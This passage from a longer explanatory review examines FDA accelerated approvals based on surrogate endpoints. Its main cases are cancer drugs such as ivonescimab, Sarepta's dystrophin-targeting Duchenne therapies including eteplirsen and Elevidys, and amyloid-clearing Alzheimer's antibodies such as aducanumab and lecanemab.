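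The study also examined all 48 conversions of approvals granted since 2013. FDA based 40% of them on overall survival and 44% on progression-free survival. None of the 28 conversions up to 2020 relied on response rate, but 7 of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did. McIntyre gives the example of capmatinib, a lung cancer drug that won accelerated approval in 2020 because it shrank tumors. FDA granted regular approval two years later for the same reason, with data from 160 patients instead of 97 and still no comparison group. The added data made the estimated response rate more precise but did not show whether patients lived longer.

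BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* attacked the study for treating a lack of survival data as a lack of benefit. Its main example was imatinib, which turned a usually fatal leukemia into a manageable disease. FDA granted imatinib accelerated approval based on surrogate endpoints in 2001 and converted this to regular approval two years later based on progression-free survival. According to BioCentury, no one has run or ever will run a randomized trial designed to show that imatinib lengthens life.

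The objection is sound for imatinib, but it doesn't carry over easily to other drugs. McIntyre points out that chronic myeloid leukemia has validated surrogates, which measure how completely a drug has eliminated the cells whose genetic defect drives the disease. These surrogates resemble viral load in HIV. Most solid tumors have no comparable measure, and a tumor that has shrunk by 30% may still contain the cells that will kill the patient.

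Usually, no confirmatory trial follows a regular approval based on a surrogate. According to Al-Faruque, most of the approvals of this kind that Shkabari and colleagues counted in their 2026 JAMA study expanded the use of a drug already on sale. Experience with the drug gives doctors some idea of its side effects, but it doesn't establish that delaying progression in a new group of patients will lengthen their lives, as bevacizumab's record in breast cancer shows.

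### How many years of life early access added

Delays in approving effective drugs also harm patients. Ágnes Benedict and colleagues, from the consultancy Evidera and the drug company Johnson & Johnson, estimated that early access to cancer drugs had added about 263,000 years of life among 911,000 US patients by 2022. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite this figure among the successes of accelerated approval. They also report that Merck credits the pathway with bringing pembrolizumab to patients about three years sooner.

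*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate estimate for Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. It covers 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and counts only the period before each was converted to regular approval or withdrawn. About 179,000 people used the drugs in that time and gained roughly 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. Benedict's estimate was about three and a half months, so the pathway's supporters and critics do not disagree much about the total.

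The gains were very uneven. Three approvals produced 68% of the years gained: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed with pembrolizumab for lung cancer. Another 41 produced no gain, and four were associated with shorter lives. Early use of the 90 drugs cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion. For breast cancer, each year of life gained cost about $4.5 million, because most patients received drugs that had not lengthened survival.

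The figure of 41 probably overstates the number of useless drugs. Naci and colleagues assumed no gain where a drug had no survival data, and 33 of the 90 approvals had unknown effects on survival. Their method also counts little of the benefit from a drug that works so well that FDA converts its approval quickly. But Benedict's total can mislead in the other direction if readers take it as support for every drug on the list, because a few excellent drugs can make the pathway worthwhile without justifying the weaker approvals.

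It then matters whether FDA could recognize the excellent drugs in advance. Experts interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues said a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign. Imatinib is an example. In its main trial, 76% of patients taking it had no detectable leukemia chromosomes after 18 months, compared with 15% of those taking the older drugs. But venetoclax also had a large effect in myeloma, so a large effect is not enough without some reason to think the drug is safe in those patients.

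### The refusal of ivonescimab

In November 2026 FDA refused to approve ivonescimab, a drug that had clearly delayed progression. Ivonescimab is an antibody that blocks both VEGF, the target of bevacizumab, and PD-1, the immune brake that pembrolizumab blocks. Summit Therapeutics and its Chinese partner, Akeso, wanted to sell it for use with chemotherapy in patients whose lung cancer had mutations in the EGFR gene and had stopped responding to drugs aimed at those mutations.

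OncLive's *FDA Issues CRL to Ivonescimab Plus Chemo* (2026) reports the results of HARMONi, which randomly assigned 438 patients to chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or a placebo. Median progression-free survival was 6.8 months on ivonescimab and 4.4 months on the placebo. Median overall survival was 16.8 months on ivonescimab and 14.0 months on the placebo, but the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Serious side effects from treatment affected 28% of patients on ivonescimab and 15% on the placebo. FDA concluded that without a significant survival benefit, the delay in progression did not outweigh the drug's risks.

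Summit also submitted a later analysis with longer follow-up of Western patients. The hazard ratio for death was 0.78 (0.62–0.98), almost the same as the original 0.79, but the confidence interval now excluded 1. The oncologist Natasha Leighl argues in *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab* (2026) that the difference is real and that the later data are stronger. She may well be right about the drug, but a company that can reanalyze its data after narrowly missing significance has more than one chance to get a p-value below 0.05, so the second result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

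Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026), an investor article that summarizes the agency's letter, reports that FDA also objected to how much of the evidence came from China. Of the 275 progressions and deaths in the analysis of progression-free survival, 257 (93%) occurred in patients enrolled there. Chinese sites had started enrolling in January 2022, but North American and European sites did not start until May 2023. FDA had raised the problem with Summit in March 2023. Later survival data from Western patients favored the drug, with a hazard ratio of 0.84, but the confidence interval (0.53 to 1.32) was too wide to be conclusive.

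Ivonescimab has extended survival in other lung cancer patients. CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) reports that in HARMONi-6, a trial in previously untreated patients, median survival was 27.9 months with ivonescimab and 23.7 months with another PD-1 drug, each combined with chemotherapy. The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026) reports that patients in a different trial lived longer with ivonescimab than with pembrolizumab. These results make a true benefit in HARMONi more plausible, although those patients had a different form of the disease or had not yet exhausted their first treatments.

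FDA has not adopted a general rule that cancer drugs must lengthen survival. On November 24, less than two weeks after its letter to Summit, it approved bezuclastinib, combined with an older drug, for a rare tumor of the digestive tract. The combination had raised median progression-free survival from 9.2 to 16.5 months. Nexithon Technologies attributes the different regulatory outcomes to the larger delay in progression and the lack of good alternatives for those patients, which is consistent with how FDA says it weighs surrogates.

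Summit's next application may test how far that flexibility goes. On November 30 the company announced results from a trial of 603 patients with previously untreated squamous lung cancer, in which ivonescimab delayed progression by four months compared with pembrolizumab. Each drug was again combined with chemotherapy. About 60% of the patients came from North America and Europe, which weakens the objection about geography. Survival was better with ivonescimab, but the difference was not yet statistically significant, and Summit has not committed to seeking approval before it has more data on deaths.

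## Duchenne muscular dystrophy and the dystrophin measure

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy decline over many years, and the disease is rare, so a trial that measured survival would take far too long. The FDA has instead approved drugs for it based on the amount of dystrophin, a muscle protein, in a biopsy. Four of these drugs, all from Sarepta Therapeutics, raised the measured amount of dystrophin, but each has missed the main goal of a randomized trial that tested how well boys move.

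### Why dystrophin looked like a sound surrogate

Dystrophin protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. Boys with Duchenne have a mutation that leaves them with almost none, so their muscle breaks down and is replaced by fat and scar tissue. Most stop walking by their early teens, and they die of heart or respiratory failure between their teens and their thirties. Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, says the disease affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Steroids delay the loss of walking by several years but don't replace the missing dystrophin.

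Becker muscular dystrophy results from other mutations in the same gene. People with Becker typically make 10 to 50% of the normal amount of dystrophin, in a shortened form that partly works, and many of them can walk well into adulthood. This suggested that a drug could make Duchenne milder by helping boys produce some shortened dystrophin. The case for dystrophin as a surrogate endpoint resembled the one for viral load in HIV, because the lack of dystrophin causes Duchenne.

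Nobody knew how much dystrophin a boy would need. Unger cites a study of 33 patients with Becker muscular dystrophy in which severity was not closely related to dystrophin levels, although all four patients with levels below 10% had weak muscles and early symptoms. Becker patients have also had their dystrophin since before birth, whereas a drug adds it to muscle that is already damaged.

### Eteplirsen and the size of the effect

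Cells copy the dystrophin gene into RNA in segments called exons, join the segments together and read the result three letters at a time. In many boys with Duchenne, some exons are missing and the rest no longer fit together, so the cell misreads everything after the gap. Eteplirsen is a short synthetic strand that binds to exon 51 and makes the cell leave it out. In about 13% of patients, skipping this exon lets the cell read the rest correctly and make a shortened protein like the one in Becker muscular dystrophy.

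Sarepta first tested eteplirsen in 12 boys, with four on each of two doses and four on a placebo for 24 weeks. A 2013 paper reported a large rise in dystrophin, and Sarepta publicized the result. The researchers had counted the share of muscle fibers that showed any dystrophin, so a fiber with a trace counted as much as one with a normal amount. At FDA's request, three pathologists who did not know which boys had received the drug reexamined the images and found a much smaller effect.

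The Western blot, another laboratory test, measures how much of a particular protein a sample contains. After 180 weeks of treatment, the boys averaged 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin, even though 17% of their muscle fibers counted as positive. Some of that dystrophin may have been there before treatment, but only three of the 11 boys had usable earlier samples for comparison.

FDA therefore asked for samples from a second trial and sent staff to watch the laboratory work. In 12 boys with usable results, dystrophin rose over 48 weeks by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal amount, depending on how the analysts treated very low readings. Only one boy gained more than 1%. In the first trial, eteplirsen had not improved the distance boys could walk in six minutes. FDA's reviewers concluded that those boys had declined over about three and a half years much like untreated boys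 elsewhere.

### The dispute inside FDA

FDA's reviewers unanimously recommended rejecting eteplirsen, and in April 2016 its outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center, decided to approve it anyway. Ellis Unger, who directed the office responsible for the review, appealed her decision to the commissioner. FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) includes his appeal and an account of Woodcock's reasons.

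Unger accepted that dystrophin was the right thing to measure and that eteplirsen increased it, but he objected that the increase was too small. Experts had proposed about 10% of normal as the minimum for a measurable benefit, and the drug had added about 0.3%. Unger compared the effect to clearing 1/32 of an inch from ten inches of snow. A trace of an enzyme can be useful because each molecule acts many times, but dystrophin is a structural support.

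The reviewers also thought the proposed dose of 30 mg per kilogram a week was too low and wanted Sarepta to test at least 200 mg. Unger warned that if a rise of 0.3% in dystrophin was enough to justify approval, any statistically significant rise would be. He called eteplirsen "a scientifically elegant placebo" and predicted that it would stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed a benefit.

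Woodcock replied that nobody could state a minimum because no drug had ever raised dystrophin in patients. The older studies behind the 10% figure used inconsistent tests, and she thought that differences below 10% probably mattered. A low average could also hide a few boys who responded well. She argued that a drug did not have to turn Duchenne into Becker to be worthwhile, since even six more months of walking would matter to a boy. She told the advisers that FDA worries a great deal about approving useless drugs and too little about the harm to patients when it rejects useful ones. She thought FDA had to accept some wrong decisions under accelerated approval.

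She also pointed out that boys with more dystrophin had declined less on a standard movement score. Unger repeated the analysis using every visit instead of just the first and last, and found a weaker relationship that depended on one or two boys. With so few patients, it could have been due to chance.

Woodcock also gave a financial reason for approval. She told an internal review board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized," because without an approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. The board found that Unger had been able to make his case, but it was troubled that Woodcock had announced her intention to approve the drug before the reviewers had finished drafting their reviews. Its chair, the acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, separately concluded that the data did not support approval and criticized Sarepta for promoting misleading results. The commissioner,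 Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, according to BioPharma Dive, and FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

Unger's argument that dystrophin levels from different laboratories are not comparable weakens his own 10% figure. But this does little to support Woodcock's position, because the law requires a reason to expect a benefit, and her reasons to doubt the 10% minimum were better than her reasons to believe that 0.3% would help.

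### What families asked for

More than 50 people registered to speak at the advisers' meeting, and Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval. Families argued that muscle lost to Duchenne does not come back, so a boy who waits years for a better trial is harmed by the delay even if the drug is eventually approved. They regarded slower decline as a benefit in itself. They also cared about whether a boy could still lift a cup to his mouth or turn over in bed, which the six-minute walk test does not measure. And they thought that people who would die without treatment should be able to accept more uncertainty than a regulator would accept for them.

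Jenn McNary, a prominent advocate, had two sons with the disease. The younger was in the eteplirsen trial and could still walk, while his older brother had been unable to join and used a wheelchair. Some Duchenne specialists also supported approval, arguing that any dystrophin was likely to help and that the treated boys had done better than earlier patients.

These comparisons could not show whether the drug worked, because Duchenne progresses at different speeds even among brothers, and the trial had accepted only boys who could still walk. The argument about lost time is harder to dismiss, but it is strongest when a drug has a good chance of working, and early access also brings burdens and risks for patients. Eteplirsen requires weekly infusions, often through a permanent catheter that can become infected. Unger also feared that boys would be reluctant to stop taking it to join a trial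 of a better drug.

### Two related drugs and the ESSENCE trial

Sarepta developed golodirsen to skip exon 53 and casimersen to skip exon 45, so they suit other groups of boys. FDA rejected golodirsen in 2019, partly because of infections and possible kidney damage. Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* describes how Peter Stein, a senior FDA official, reversed the decision on appeal, while noting that Sarepta had failed to run eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. Golodirsen received accelerated approval that December, and casimersen followed in 2021. Dystrophin levels averaged about 1.0% of normal on golodirsen and 1.7% on casimersen.

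ESSENCE, the confirmatory trial for the two Sarepta drugs, compared them with a placebo for 96 weeks. The trial took nine years (Beaney, 2025, *Two of Sarepta’s DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint*). Its main measure was how fast boys could climb four steps. The results came in November 2025, and treated boys were faster by only 0.06 steps per second (NeurologyLive, 2026), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.309). The most important secondary measures showed no significant benefit either.

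Sarepta (2025) blamed the pandemic and said the drugs had a meaningful effect after excluding the affected data. According to the charity Duchenne UK, 43% of participants affected by the pandemic missed consecutive doses. Missed doses could have weakened a real effect, but the full trial was the planned test, and excluding patients afterwards raises the same doubt as Summit's reanalysis of ivonescimab.

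Results for a competitor's drug, viltolarsen, make the pandemic a less convincing explanation. Viltolarsen also skips exon 53, and in a small study it raised dystrophin to about 6% of normal, well above the levels on Sarepta's drugs. FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2020. In 2024 its manufacturer reported that boys on viltolarsen did no better than boys on a placebo in the main test, how quickly they could stand up. The trial lasted only 48 weeks, which may have been too short to show a slow benefit, but it does not support the idea that a few percent of normal dystrophin is enough.

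### Elevidys, a surrogate that measured the product

Exon-skipping drugs help a boy use his own dystrophin gene, whereas Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy, gives him a new one. The full gene is too long to fit inside the virus that carries it into muscle cells, so researchers designed a much shorter version. The cells use it to make micro-dystrophin, a protein about a third the size of natural dystrophin.

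The surrogate for Elevidys was the amount of micro-dystrophin in muscle 12 weeks after the infusion. A high reading shows that the virus reached the muscle and that the cells are making the protein, but not that the protein protects them. FDA's reviewers raised this problem before approval. Micro-dystrophin does not occur naturally, so researchers can't learn what a given amount of it does by studying untreated patients, as they can with the dystrophin in people with Becker. A reading of 34% of normal, the average in the later EMBARK trial, therefore cannot be compared with 34% in someone with Becker.

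Hemophilia gene therapies also make patients produce a missing protein, but doctors can measure that protein's function by testing how well the blood clots. The micro-dystrophin test measures only the amount of protein. A developer could raise that amount by giving more virus or making the gene more active, without improving the protein. More virus would also increase the risk to the liver.

In an early trial of 41 boys, Elevidys did not significantly improve movement, though boys aged 4 and 5 seemed to benefit. The FDA's advisers voted 8 to 6 in favor of accelerated approval. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's center for biological products, overruled his reviewers and granted it in June 2023 for boys aged 4 and 5.

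EMBARK, the confirmatory trial, randomly assigned 125 boys aged 4 to 7 to Elevidys or a placebo. The main outcome was the North Star score, which rates 17 tasks, such as standing on one leg, from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 34 points. After a year the score had risen by 2.6 points on Elevidys and 1.9 on the placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant. Boys this young often still gain skills, which is why both groups improved. Carey (2023) reported in *Sarepta sinks as Elevidys misses DMD endpoint in confirmatory trial* that Sarepta's shares fell when the company announced that the trial had missed its goal.

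Treated boys did get up from the floor about 0.6 seconds faster than the placebo group and cover ten meters about 0.4 seconds faster. Marks considered these secondary results sufficient and in June 2024 again overruled his reviewers, granting traditional approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. The secondary results make a small benefit plausible, but like pioglitazone's, they come from a trial that missed its main goal. EMBARK also included no patients who could no longer walk, so the case for approval in that group rested largely on the amount of micro-dystrophin.

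Sarepta has since reported that, after three years, treated boys were doing better than untreated boys from other studies. This was no longer a randomized comparison, because the placebo group had received Elevidys after the first year.

### The deaths and the shipping dispute

In March and June 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Doctors set the dose by body weight, so older patients receive more virus, which may have increased their risk. In July it emerged that a man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus, had also died of liver failure. The likely cause of these deaths was the virus or the immune response to it, an off-pathway effect that measuring micro-dystrophin in muscle could not have predicted.

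Sarepta had already stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. On July 18 the FDA asked it to stop all shipments, and the company refused, saying it saw no new danger for patients who could walk. It agreed three days later. Families of boys awaiting treatment objected that the deaths had occurred in a different group, that parents and doctors could weigh the risk themselves, and that the boys might not get another chance to preserve muscle. On July 28 the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. In November 2025 it removed the approval for those who could not and added its most prominent type of warning about liver failure.

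European regulators judged the same kind of evidence differently, recommending against approval of eteplirsen in 2018 and of Elevidys in 2025.

### Where the drugs stand in late 2026

All four Sarepta drugs are still on the US market.

| Drug | Protein in muscle, % of normal | Randomized test of movement | US status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen | 0.4% to 0.9% | No effect on walking distance in 12 boys | Accelerated approval |
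| Golodirsen | 1.0% | Missed main goal (ESSENCE) | Accelerated approval, conversion under review |
| Casimersen | 1.7% | Missed main goal (ESSENCE) | Accelerated approval, conversion under review |
| Elevidys | 34% (micro-dystrophin) | Missed main goal (EMBARK) | Traditional approval, only for patients aged 4 and over who can walk |

After ESSENCE failed, Sarepta's chief executive said he saw no risk that golodirsen and casimersen would lose their authorization, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The company asked FDA to convert both to traditional approval, based on the ESSENCE results and weaker evidence from patients treated outside trials. Sarepta's *A Letter to the Duchenne Community* (2026) told families in June that FDA had accepted the applications for review, which means only that they are complete, and aimed to decide by February 28,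 2027.

Fidler (2026) reports in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that Elevidys sales are declining and that Sarepta has lost most of its market value in two years. The company is now testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can make the gene therapy safer for patients who cannot walk. Sarepta (2026) expects to finish enrolling these patients by the end of the year and to have 12-week results in early 2027.

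REGENXBIO may seek FDA approval for a rival gene therapy, RGX-202, on similar evidence. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), a patient group, published the company's results from 31 participants. The main endpoint was again the amount of micro-dystrophin, and 93% of participants had more than 10% of the normal level after 12 weeks. According to BioPharma Dive, REGENXBIO says FDA is open to this surrogate if it correlates with how patients do. Among the nine boys followed for a year, those with more micro-dystrophin improved more on the North Star score.

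That correlation is preliminary evidence, but it comes from nine boys who all received the treatment. Boys with healthier muscle may both make more micro-dystrophin and perform better, even if the protein does not help them. The same problem arose with the patients who responded to the drugs in CAST. REGENXBIO has at least finished dosing participants in its confirmatory study before applying, and it hopes for accelerated approval in the second half of 2027 (REGENXBIO, 2026).

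## Aducanumab and amyloid plaque

FDA approved aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021. The agency had results from two randomized trials with nearly 3,300 patients, whereas the only randomized trial of eteplirsen had enrolled 12 boys when FDA approved that drug for Duchenne. Aducanumab removed amyloid plaque from the brain in both trials but slowed patients' decline in only one. FDA concluded that these results did not establish a benefit, but approved the drug because it removed plaque.

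### The amyloid hypothesis and plaque scans

Amyloid beta is a protein fragment that the brain produces throughout life. In people with Alzheimer's disease, it clumps into plaques between brain cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this buildup sets off the disease by causing another protein, tau, to form tangles inside the cells, which then die. If the hypothesis is right, a drug that removes amyloid early enough should slow memory loss.

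The best evidence for the hypothesis is genetic. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) describes families with mutations in genes that affect how the body makes amyloid. Relatives who inherit a mutation accumulate plaque and usually develop Alzheimer's in middle age. But the failure of pelacarsen in heart disease shows that lowering a genetically supported cause late in life may not help. Plaque builds up for decades and then levels off years before serious symptoms appear. Greenberg, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues (2025) also note in *A review of public comments* that the amount of plaque is a poor guide to how impaired a patient is.

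Doctors measure plaque with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to plaque, and a scanner records how much of the tracer stays in the brain. In studies that compared scans with later autopsies, the tracers detected 88% to 98% of brains with substantial plaque. Researchers report the results in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for people without amyloid buildup and 100 the average for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia.

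A 2006 paper reported that Aβ*56, a soluble form of amyloid, impaired memory in rats. Most of the paper's authors agreed to retract it in 2024 because it contained manipulated images. The retraction has little bearing on PET-measured plaque as a surrogate endpoint. PET tracers do not detect soluble forms of amyloid, and FDA did not rely on Aβ*56 when it accepted plaque as a surrogate.

### What earlier drugs had done

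Seven members of FDA's advisory committee later counted more than two dozen amyloid therapies that had reached late-stage trials without showing a meaningful clinical benefit, according to Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA*. Most of these trials were poor tests of plaque removal. Chen and colleagues report that the antibodies bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab barely changed plaque at the doses tested. Drugs that block the production of amyloid, such as verubecestat, reduced plaque only slightly. The trials may have failed because plaque doesn't matter or because the drugs removed too little of it.

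The FDA said in its 2018 guidance that there was not enough reliable evidence to treat an effect on amyloid as reasonably likely to predict benefit. That guidance was still in force when the agency approved aducanumab.

### EMERGE and ENGAGE

Aducanumab was the first antibody to remove large amounts of plaque. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia from Alzheimer's. Patients received monthly infusions of a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for about 18 months.

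The main outcome was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), a scale described in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total ranges from 0 to 18.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The analysis used data up to December 2018 and assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials. Seven months later Biogen announced that a larger dataset, with additional results collected before the trials stopped, gave a different result.

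In EMERGE, scores worsened by 1.35 points on the high dose and 1.74 on the placebo, so patients on the drug declined 22% less. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the difference as −0.39 points (−0.69 to −0.09). In ENGAGE, the difference was 0.03 points in favor of the placebo (−0.26 to 0.33). Yet the high dose removed 59% of plaque in ENGAGE and 71% in EMERGE.

Biogen and FDA's neurology reviewers had two main explanations for the discrepancy. A few patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group had declined unusually fast, and fewer patients in that trial had received the full dose. Both trials first gave a lower dose to carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's and of brain swelling on the drug. When Biogen later raised the carriers' dose, ENGAGE was further along than the other trial.

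FDA's statisticians were not persuaded. They reported that removing three of the four fastest decliners did not change ENGAGE's result, according to minutes in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. Among EMERGE patients who enrolled after the dose change, the low dose appeared to work better than the high dose. EMERGE's placebo group also declined more after the change than ENGAGE's did, which may have made the drug look better.

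Chance is a simpler explanation for the trials' conflicting results. Averaging the two high-dose results gives a difference of about −0.18 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.39 to 0.03. A drug with a small true benefit, or almost none, could have produced one encouraging trial and one disappointing trial.

### How FDA changed its basis for approval

FDA staff worked unusually closely with Biogen on the data. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year. FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. FDA's internal review later called the joint document inappropriate because the agency's own experts disagreed about the drug.

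In November 2020 the committee voted on whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). Billy Dunn, who ran FDA's neuroscience office, had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy.

An internal FDA council reached a similar view on April 7, 2021. Most of its members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for traditional approval and recommended a third trial. One senior official suggested accelerated approval, but the council did not discuss it further. Senior officials met on April 26 to consider that route. Most supported it, but the head of the biostatistics office said the evidence did not support any type of approval. Two days later FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated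 approval, which it granted on June 7. FDA never asked the advisory committee whether plaque was a suitable surrogate.

### The case for approval

Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) explained the agency's reasoning in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They accepted that the trials had not proved a benefit, but accelerated approval does not require such proof. EMERGE had favored the high dose on its main outcome and three other scales, including one that measures daily activities. A smaller early trial had linked higher doses to less plaque and slower decline.

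Their best argument was that if the earlier failed drugs had removed little plaque, their trials could not show that removing a lot of it was useless. Two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, had removed much more, and their mid-stage trials suggested slower decline. FDA's pharmacologists found that, across drugs and doses, groups that lost more plaque tended to decline less.

Dunn and colleagues also stressed the harm of waiting, much as Duchenne families had. Patients could not regain brain function lost during another trial, and many had told FDA they would accept uncertainty in return for earlier access.

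### A surrogate in place of disappointing results

Regulators used CD4 counts because HIV patients could not wait for clinical results. With aducanumab, FDA already had clinical results and turned to the surrogate after deciding that they were not good enough. That is a much weaker reason to use a surrogate. ENGAGE had tested whether removing plaque with this drug slows decline, and patients had not benefited.

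The case for using plaque as a surrogate also depended partly on the clinical results it was supposed to replace. Chen and colleagues describe an analysis of aducanumab in which groups that lost more plaque had a larger clinical benefit. The analysis included EMERGE and the early trial, as well as the low-dose group from ENGAGE, but not ENGAGE's high-dose group, where patients lost a lot of plaque without benefiting. Biogen had reasons to think that group was unusual, but leaving it out removed the clearest counterexample and made plaque look like a better surrogate.

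Using accelerated approval as a fallback gives a company two chances at approval with the same trials. A drug that doesn't win traditional approval by helping patients can still win accelerated approval through its effect on the surrogate endpoint. A useless drug that reliably clears plaque would be approved this way. The best defense of FDA's decision is that aducanumab's clinical results were contradictory rather than uniformly negative, but contradictory results are normally a reason to run another trial.

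### Three resignations and Medicare's decision

Three members of the advisory committee, Aaron Kesselheim, David Knopman and Joel Perlmutter, resigned. Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" (Higgins, Wasef and Kwakowsky, 2026, *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*). The FDA had also approved aducanumab for anyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages of the disease. A month later, the FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request.

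Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a research group that assesses drug prices, put a fair price at $3,000 to $8,400. Most people with Alzheimer's are old enough for Medicare, and Biogen had estimated that the drug could cost the program $12 billion in one year. In December 2021 the company halved the price because few doctors were prescribing the drug.

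Medicare must pay for treatments that are "reasonable and necessary," a different standard from FDA's. In April 2022, Medicare decided to cover amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only for patients in randomized trials. Greenberg and colleagues write that Medicare had never before proposed such a condition for a drug. The decision applied to the whole class, so it affected drugs that FDA had not yet approved. Supporters saw it as a necessary check on a bad approval. Critics said Medicare was overruling FDA and denying patients the early access that accelerated approval is supposed to provide.

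Aducanumab had few patients and almost no revenue when Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. Biogen also ended the confirmatory trial, ENVISION, which FDA had required to report by 2030, so the trial will not establish whether the drug worked. Congress had already tightened the rules for confirmatory trials.

### Lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab

Three other antibodies that clear large amounts of plaque have completed late-stage trials, which test the surrogate better than aducanumab's data do. The plaque figures for lecanemab and donanemab come from *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease*. The donanemab row covers patients with low or medium levels of tau.

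| Drug (trial) | Length | Plaque compared with placebo, centiloids | CDR-SB compared with placebo, points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | 18 months | −59 | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) | 18 months | −88 | −0.67 (−0.95 to −0.40) |
| Gantenerumab (GRADUATE I) | 27 months | −66 | −0.31 (−0.66 to 0.05) |
| Gantenerumab (GRADUATE II) | 27 months | −56 | −0.19 (−0.55 to 0.17) |

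Patients on lecanemab declined 27% less than those on a placebo, and patients on donanemab declined 36% less. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, then traditional approval that July based on the Clarity AD trial. Donanemab received traditional approval in July 2024. Gantenerumab missed its main goal in both trials, and its manufacturer, Roche, abandoned it.

All of these antibodies can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain, probably because amyloid also collects in the walls of blood vessels, which can leak when an antibody dislodges it. Brain scans showed swelling in 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab, compared with about 2% on a placebo. Full-dose aducanumab caused swelling in 35% of patients, and about a quarter of those with swelling had symptoms, most often headaches. Small bleeds also became more common. Most cases resolve, but a few are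 fatal, and three patients in the donanemab trial died after serious swelling or bleeding. Unlike torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, the swelling probably results from what the drugs are designed to do, which is clear amyloid, so it may be hard to avoid.

### Whether clearing plaque helps at all

Lecanemab and donanemab very probably slow decline. Each outperformed a placebo in a large randomized trial, and chance is unlikely to explain both results. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 meta-analysis, also found significantly slower decline for the class as a whole, mainly because of these two drugs.

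One serious objection is that side effects can reveal who is taking the drug. A patient who needs extra scans for brain swelling may guess that they are being treated, and the CDR-SB depends on what patients and relatives tell the interviewer. FDA's reviewers checked for this in EMERGE and found similar results in treated patients with and without swelling or bleeding. Gantenerumab provides further evidence against the objection. It caused swelling in about a quarter of patients, so its trials should have found a larger apparent benefit if correct guesses were enough to produce one.

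### Whether the benefit is large enough to matter

Lecanemab's advantage was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, less than the smallest possible change in the score for a single area. Researchers have estimated that the smallest change doctors consider meaningful in an individual patient is about one to two points. But the 0.45 points is an average difference between groups, so it can't be compared directly with that threshold, and some patients may benefit more.

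If decline is steady, patients on the placebo would have reached the lecanemab group's 18-month score after about 13 months, so the drug delayed decline by about five months. A few more months of managing money or recognizing places could matter a great deal to some families, while others may not notice the difference or may not think it worth regular infusions, repeated brain scans and a small risk of a fatal bleed. The benefit would be much larger if the gap between the groups kept widening for years, but the randomized trials were too short to show whether it does.

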